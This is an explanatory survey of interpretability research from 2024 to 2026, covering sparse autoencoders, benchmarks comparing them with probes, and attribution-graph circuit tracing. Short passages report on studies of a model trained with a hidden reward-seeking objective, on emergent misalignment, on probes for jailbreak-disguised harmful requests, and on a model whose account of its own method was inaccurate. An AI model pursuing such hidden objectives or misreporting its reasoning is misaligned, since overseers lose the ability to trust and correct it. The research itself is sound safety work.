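"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) also reported features related to deception, flattery and biological weapons. It cautioned against reading much into this, because a model can have a feature for lying without being inclined to lie.

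### Correcting the shrinkage

The penalty tends to make features too weak, a problem known as shrinkage, and in 2024 several groups changed the autoencoder to prevent it. The encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong they are, but only the first task calls for a penalty. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In their gated autoencoder, one calculation outputs 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't, another estimates the feature's strength, and the autoencoder multiplies the results. The penalty applies only to the first calculation.

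The Google DeepMind team tested this design on models with up to 7 billion parameters. It needed about half as many active features as the original design to reconstruct the models' activations similarly well. Training it took up to 50% more computation, so the team gave the original design 50% more features to make the comparison fair.

OpenAI removed the penalty altogether. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK, a method that Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had introduced in 2013. TopK keeps the k largest numbers in f and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active features, however simple or complicated it is.

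In July 2024, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues) introduced JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, which let the number of active features vary between inputs. Each feature has its own threshold. The autoencoder sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

Suppose that, before the last step of the encoder, four features have values of 5, 2, 0.3 and 0.2 on one token and 5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on another, and that everything below 0.5 is noise. The designs then give:

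| Design | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 2, 0.3, 0.2 | 5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU with the constants lowered by 0.5 | 4.5, 1.5, 0, 0 | 4.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 5, 0.4, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |

ReLU can get rid of the noise only by weakening the real features. TopK keeps the real features at full strength but lets some noise through on the second token. JumpReLU gets both right. (A gated autoencoder that uses the same directions for both of its calculations is mathematically equivalent to JumpReLU.)

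JumpReLU's loss penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. This makes training harder, because training adjusts each threshold in the direction that lowers the loss, and a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features on any one token the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solved the problem by estimating the average effect of such a change over many tokens, using the tokens where the feature's value falls close to its threshold.

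On Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, JumpReLU's copies were more accurate than the gated design's and at least as accurate as TopK's for the same number of active features. People found randomly chosen features from all three designs about equally interpretable. The new designs had improved the copies without making the features noticeably easier to understand. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) still used TopK to avoid shrinkage.

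### Sixteen million features in GPT-4

A second defect of large dictionaries was that many of their features were dead, meaning they never became active. In Anthropic's work on Claude, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left only about 12 million working features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they did nothing to prevent the problem.

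They started training with each feature's encoder and decoder directions the same, so that the feature would respond to the pattern it helped to rebuild. They also added a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With these changes, they trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the features were dead.

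The same project showed that an autoencoder could score well and still lose much of a model's performance. The usual measure compares the damage from using rebuilt activations with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also estimated that GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text about as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation. They acknowledged that many of the GPT-4 features still responded to more than one thing.

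### Gemma Scope and the spread of the method

Few people outside the companies could afford dictionaries on this scale, and nobody outside them could experiment on Claude or GPT-4. Google DeepMind addressed both problems in August 2024 with *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 400 JumpReLU autoencoders for the open Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. They covered the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, and in a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Each dictionary had between about 16,000 and 1 million features. Together they had more than 30 million, though many were probably duplicates.

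Gemma Scope took more than a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (roughly 20 million gigabytes). Anyone could download the results or browse the features on Neuronpedia. Autoencoders trained on the original 9-billion-parameter model worked almost as well on its chatbot version as those trained on that version, so researchers could often reuse them. The autoencoders did worst on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, perhaps because their training text was mostly English. In 2025 Google released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the whole Gemma 3 family, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

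The method spread quickly because it was general and easy to try. Explaining how GPT-2 chooses a name had taken a long series of experiments, and most of the findings did not carry over to other behaviours. A sparse autoencoder produced thousands of candidate features from a single run, and the same recipe worked on both a model small enough to run on a laptop and GPT-4. A student could start with one graphics processor, or skip the training and use the dictionaries that Joseph Bloom and OpenAI had released for GPT-2 small. Anthropic had put every feature from 90 of its dictionaries online, along with the texts that activated them, so sceptical readers could open a few at random and judge the labels.

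Sparse autoencoders also gave researchers metrics to improve. Anthropic and OpenAI both found that the loss fell predictably as they used more computation, much as it does for language models. Researchers could clearly compare a new design with earlier ones by plotting reconstruction accuracy against the number of active features, which helped them write papers quickly.

Reconstruction and sparsity were only proxies for how well a dictionary explained a model. Gao and colleagues pointed out that a dictionary of unlimited size could give every possible activation its own entry. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time, yet explain nothing. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a better measure and found none that satisfied them, and in August 2024 Lieberum and colleagues reported that the field still had not agreed on one. Their open questions included "Do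 SAEs really find the 'true' concepts in a model?" and whether SAEs could beat simpler methods at practical tasks.

### The cost of a complete list

The 2024 dictionaries fell far short of the complete list of features Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

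Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. Common chemical elements nearly always had one, and rare elements did not. As a rule of thumb, a dictionary with N working features was likely to include a concept that appeared at least once in N tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion working features. A combination of features can still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, features for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City, although someone searching the list for that city would not find it.

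Templeton and colleagues thought that even the one layer they had studied probably contained orders of magnitude more features than they had found. Finding all the features in every layer with the methods of the time would have taken much more computation than training Claude. Features might also be spread over several layers, in which case an autoencoder trained on one layer would capture only part of each one.

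Checking the explanations would have been expensive too. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues considered measuring how much of a layer people had understood by replacing its activations with ones that a language model predicts from the written explanations. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features and a single text of 4,096 tokens.

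## Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods, 2024 to 2026

Within a year of Gemma Scope's release, many researchers had gone from excitement about sparse autoencoders to disappointment. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga describes talking to people who say that the method doesn't work. They could mean that its features are not the units the model uses, that simpler methods do better when a researcher already knows which concept to look for, or that the method is useless. The experiments of 2024 to 2026 give good reasons to doubt that the features are the model's own units and to prefer simpler methods for known concepts, but they do not show that sparse autoencoders are useless.

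### A feature that misses "short"

A researcher who finds a feature for deception wants it to be active whenever the model represents deception. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested this reliability on a much easier property to check, the first letter of a word. They asked Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of single tokens and looked for the matching features in Gemma Scope's dictionaries.

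In one dictionary, feature 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S, and a person browsing examples would have accepted the label "starts with S". But it was inactive on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, was active instead. Feature 1085's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as feature 6510's did, but feature 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting feature 1085 to zero damaged the model's answer far more than zeroing any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

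Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens because training rewards sparsity. Suppose the model represents "snake" by a direction s, meaning "starts with S", and "short" by s + t, where t stands for the word "short" itself. Both directions have length 1 and are perpendicular. Two possible dictionaries rebuild both tokens exactly:

| Directions in the dictionary | Token | Strength of "starts with S" feature | Strength of "short" feature | Sum |
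|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and t | snake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s and t | short | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | snake | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | short | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower penalty, whether the penalty adds up the features' strengths or counts the active features. Training therefore favours it, even though its "starts with S" feature has an exception that nobody would guess from the label.

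Absorption can occur whenever one property always comes with another. Chanin and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on four invented features, and it recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When they made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared. They also found it in every one of the several hundred language model dictionaries they tested, and changing a dictionary's size or sparsity did not get rid of it.

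Feature splitting does less harm, because a researcher can find the split features and use them together. One dictionary, for example, had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase l and another for tokens starting with a capital L. But splitting raises the question of which version is the real feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions in another one's dictionary. They found that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so a larger dictionary does not necessarily get closer to indivisible units.

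### Different features from different starting weights

A method that found a model's true features should find much the same ones whatever random weights its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Each had about 33,000 features. An algorithm paired every feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

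"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two trained on the same layer of a Pythia model shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30% were shared. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but some of the rest had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

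The number of features that autoencoders have in common depends partly on their design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the original ReLU design, had found more than 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU and gated autoencoders than with TopK, so TopK, which researchers had adopted to prevent shrinkage, made the features less stable. Longer training increased the overlap.

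In these experiments, larger dictionaries agreed less across runs. If each run were finding a different part of one long list of true features, larger dictionaries should eventually agree more, because each would cover more of the list. This result is strong evidence against treating any current dictionary as the model's own list of concepts, though such a list may still exist and a better method might find it.

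Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders and automatic labelling seemed to work about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones. agarriga thinks this is probably due more to the poor quality of automatic labels than to the autoencoders. Either way, a plausible label on a feature is weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

### AxBench

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can be useful without containing the model's true units, so researchers began comparing them with other methods on practical tasks.

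*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether methods could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. It used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and took 500 concepts for each task from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope's features. GPT-4o mini wrote texts that contained each concept. The detection test also included difficult texts that used a related word in another sense. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

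For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. For example, a fluent answer that praised the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the user's question would score zero.

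| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, using the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, choosing the feature with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

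The difference between average activations, one of the simplest methods, beat sparse autoencoders on both tasks. But most of the autoencoders' disadvantage in detection came from the labels given to their features. When Wu and colleagues ignored the published labels and chose the feature that best separated the labelled examples, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They accepted that automatic labels were partly responsible, since these tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. Even so, the improved score was only slightly above the 0.914 from counting words, which uses nothing from inside the model.

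Choosing features by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. Linear probes detected concepts very well but were even worse at steering than sparse autoencoders, so a direction that detects a concept well may be poor for changing behaviour. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns both tasks from labelled examples. It scored 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering.

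### Probing on 113 datasets

AxBench used artificial texts, and the simplest methods had plenty of labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published a month later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for harder conditions in which sparse autoencoders might have an advantage. If a sparse autoencoder separates a model's concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn an irrelevant pattern.

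"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each dataset, the researchers ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those features. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that used the model's original activations.

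With so many methods and settings to try, a researcher could easily pick an autoencoder that did best on the test data by chance. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset using separate validation data, and only then measured its accuracy on the test data. They did this once with the five standard methods alone and once with sparse autoencoders added. With plenty of balanced data, they selected a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. Adding autoencoders also brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, the standard classifier did better when some labels were wrong, and usually when the test texts differed from the training texts.

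One of those differences was language. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature was not active on the French phrase, and its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate that it would fail there.

Anthropic had earlier reported that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in a test on one biology dataset. Its method used each feature's highest activation across the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they applied Anthropic's method to 60 of their datasets, sparse autoencoders won 19.6% of the comparisons, up from 2.2% with the last token. They then gave the standard probes a better way to combine tokens, and the sparse autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7%. In a companion post, *takeaways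 from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that they had repeatedly been "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs" until they tried a stronger baseline.

The comparison measures only whether the features make better classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might give little advantage over an ordinary probe.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

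In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They chose this task because it matters to companies in practice, and because users disguise harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

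The researchers included some jailbreaks in the training data and held out others for the final test. They also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one that asked the model only to count the words in a dangerous instruction. A good probe had to respond to what the user wanted, because alarming words also appeared in harmless requests.

An ordinary linear probe scored over 0.999 on the final test, even though it had never seen those jailbreaks. The best single dictionary feature could not fit the training examples. Probes using around 20 features fit them and worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, where the team had expected them to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. On the unfamiliar requests, a linear probe also did worse with the autoencoder's reconstructed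 activations than with the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

After this and similar results elsewhere, the team made improving sparse autoencoders a lower research priority, as part of a wider change of strategy. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but said they did not consider the method useless. They were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design that seemed to reduce absorption substantially.

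Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even if a dictionary separated every concept perfectly, a classifier limited to a few of those concepts might not handle unfamiliar data any better. He thought the result counted more against the usefulness of interpretability for this task than against sparse autoencoders. Another reader suggested that the model's own concept of "harmful" might differ slightly from the definition in the datasets. A probe would learn the datasets' definition, while an autoencoder might correctly find the model's concept.

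Nanda, who led the DeepMind team, replied that the team had changed priorities because of several failed applications and the defects in the dictionaries, as well as this experiment. He also thought a technique justified on practical grounds should help detect harmful intent, which seems a fair standard. But Marks's objection limits what the test can show about whether the features match the model's concepts.

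### Finding something nobody was looking for

A researcher training a probe must already have a concept in mind and examples of it. Training a sparse autoencoder requires neither, so it might help someone who doesn't know what to look for. Kenny Peng and colleagues made this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*.

While looking through the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, Smith and colleagues at DeepMind noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have done well just by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before running the main comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the autoencoder had revealed.

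Anthropic ran a more ambitious test, an auditing game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective: to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of them found it, using techniques that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

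The game showed that sparse autoencoders can help in a realistic investigation, but not that they were necessary. Marks, who had helped run it, later pointed out that semantic search, which finds training documents by their meaning, had been a good alternative.

OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the features active in GPT-4o before and after such training. One feature that became more active was associated with morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up in the original model produced harmful answers, and turning it down in the retrained model reduced them. The researchers found this feature without having to guess in advance that a kind of character would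 be involved.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda called sparse autoencoders "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but said they did worse than linear probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a concept the researcher already had in mind.

Sparse autoencoders' advantage in discovery is less well supported than their disadvantage in detection, because fewer studies have compared discovery methods directly. In some cases, simpler methods have later led to similar discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences and used it to find many wrong labels in a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. They later found that an ordinary classifier trained on the same data revealed the same kinds of mistakes, though the feature was more accurate on the mislabelled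 sentences themselves. These examples show that sparse autoencoders can be useful, but not how often a simpler method would have found the same thing.

### The reply to AxBench and continued use

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders because of the labels given to their features. They labelled features using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by subject. A feature that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others received the label "baseball". They ignored rare tags, filtered out features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

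With these features, steering Gemma 2 9B worked far better than in the original benchmark. For several forums, it scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The steered answers could still be odd. When the researchers turned up an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

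The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair, because LoRA's score came from AxBench's 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested well-matched features for popular subjects. Prompting also did better on their subjects than on AxBench's concepts, so some of the improvement probably came from easier concepts. But feature steering nearly matched prompting at including the concept in answers, which suggests that the labels mattered too. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the same method. Their reply weakens AxBench's conclusion about steering but does not reverse it. The better labels also required labelled data.

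Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, even though it had given sparse autoencoder research lower priority nine months earlier. The collection includes sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation. *Sparse Coding*, Shallow Review's summary of research in the area, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on it.

Anthropic also kept using the method to investigate its models. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describe the usual procedure. Researchers find a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly, then look for important features that were active, such as ones for distress or for recognising a test. They can use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace how the behaviour arose. But even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many related to syntax or particular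 words.

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to reduce the clutter in autoencoder features by averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn and training an autoencoder on the averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. On Qwen-2.5-7B's activations for this conversation, the most active features in an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active feature in the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which features described a turn more completely, it chose the new ones 77% of the time. The new features were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because the ordinary features often recorded the exact words.

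## Circuit tracing and the methods that followed, 2025 to 2026

The sparse autoencoders of 2024 produced long lists of candidate features but did not show how a model computes one feature from others. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a way to diagram the computation behind a single answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

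### A substitute for the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activation, so it doesn't capture the computation between layers. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, also using only a few active features, so it can replace the layer. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had already traced circuits through transcoders in 2024.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, then

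aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁→ₖ a₁ + D₂→ₖ a₂ + … + Dₖ→ₖ aₖ.

Here aₖ lists the activations of layer k's features, the E and D matrices are learned, and ŷₖ is the predicted output of the MLP layer. As with a sparse autoencoder, training balances accuracy against sparsity.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the explanation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

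The researchers replaced all of a model's MLP layers with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model. They tested one built from an 18-layer model on tokens that the original predicted correctly but without high confidence. Its top prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so a replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer without some correction.

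### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers did the following:

1. They ran Haiku on the prompt, saved its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream, and held these fixed in the replacement model.
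2. At each layer and position, they added an error term equal to the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. The repaired model then gave exactly Haiku's output on this prompt.
3. They calculated how much each token, active feature and error term contributed to every later feature and to the answer.
4. They removed the parts that had little influence on the answer.
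5. They labelled the remaining features by hand and grouped similar ones.
6. They changed groups of features in Haiku itself and compared the effects with the diagram.

The third step is simple because, with attention and rescaling fixed, only addition and multiplication by constants separate one feature from the next. The influence of feature s on feature t is

influence = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ adds up all the direct connections between the two. The influences on a feature add up to its value before the threshold. With invented numbers, a feature that favours saying "Austin" might receive:

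| Source | Activation | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" feature | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Error term | | | −0.4 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

If the threshold is 1, the "Austin" feature is active with a strength of 3. Setting the "Texas" feature to −4 would lower the total to −1 and turn the "Austin" feature off.

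An attribution graph is a diagram of all these influences. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes 90% of the features and other nodes, while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate the features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

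Inhibiting the Dallas features in Haiku weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made the model output something other than a capital. The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. When they substituted these for the Texas features in the original prompt, Haiku output "Sacramento".

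The changed answers are the best evidence here. The intervention technique holds features before a chosen layer at set values, so some of the effects on other features are guaranteed to match the graph, but Haiku's output is not.

### Rhymes, sums and unfamiliar names

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead and changed words in the middle of the line to lead up to it. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planning features in only about half the poems they investigated. Haiku may not have planned ahead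 in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together they gave 95. The second path includes what the researchers call a lookup table feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. As with the athletes' names, a single feature could not detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, because any feature active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4.

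The 6-and-9 feature also helped Haiku with the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number, 36, to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, which shows that a model's account of its method can differ from the method it uses.

Other graphs showed that Haiku used many of the same features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only ten appeared in all three pruned graphs. Haiku also has "can't answer" features. Features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress them, so Haiku can answer a question about Michael Jordan but decline one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin.

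### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases came from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One of the main gaps arises because the method holds attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended there. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which Anthropic's 2021 work on induction heads could explain. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that Haiku copied the letter B but not how it chose B. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*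 (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns by pairs of interacting features.

Error terms are another limitation, because nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal. Ordinary graphs also omit inactive features, although an inactive "can't answer" feature may explain a false answer.

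The labels can be too broad as well. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A box labelled "say 'during'" would therefore group features that each apply only in certain contexts, and its features would vary from prompt to prompt.

More basically, the transcoder may not reach its predictions in the same way as the model. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, an interaction that the cross-layer version hides. Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. One layer later, changes to the repaired replacement model had similar effects to changes in the original, but the effects diverged substantially over further layers.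 The graphs are therefore better evidence for short steps than for long chains, unless an intervention has tested the whole chain.

### Public tools and outside work

In May 2025, Anthropic released its circuit-tracing code with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*. Participants in its fellowship programme had built the tools with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes attribution graphs for open models with trained transcoders, displays them in a browser and lets users test them by changing features. Early examples included multi-step reasoning in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

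Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath then introduced a collection of replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire. Without using transcoders, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already found that language models add numbers by combining many rough rules, which independently supported the addition result. Other researchers later traced circuits through ordinary neurons.

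Anthropic also kept studying connections within models, and in May 2026 it reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

### Five alternatives

Training transcoders and reading the graphs took a lot of work, and researchers developed five alternatives. Two are also meant to find circuits, while the other three describe what an activation contains.

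| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Aims at circuits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | training text and a limit on non-zero weights | a new model with few connections | yes |
| Parameter decomposition | a trained model's weights and example inputs | simpler pieces that add up to the weights | yes |
| Activation oracle | an activation and a question | an answer in words | no |
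| Natural language autoencoder | an activation | a description in words | no |
| Jacobian lens | an activation | a ranked list of tokens | no |

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each update, they set most of the weights to zero and kept only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They then removed every part that a simple task did not require. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

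One circuit determines whether the model closes a Python string with a single or double quotation mark. One early neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Such a circuit is easy to read partly because OpenAI trained the model to have few connections. An ordinary model may close strings in another way, so the explanation may not apply to it. Sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, which made the approach impractical for leading models.

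Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weights into pieces without changing the model. Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, who had helped revive sparse autoencoders in 2022, introduced a version with colleagues in January 2025. It searches for pieces that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any given input. For the toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, the natural decomposition has five pieces, each containing one feature's column of the weight matrix and zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is present, removing the other four pieces doesn't change the network's output.

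The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, but it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. A second version, published in June 2025, worked on slightly larger networks. It tested pieces by randomly weakening those that seemed unnecessary. Even when the pieces add up to the right weights, they can divide the computation in the wrong places, and this is easy to check only in toy networks with a known mechanism.

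### Turning activations into text

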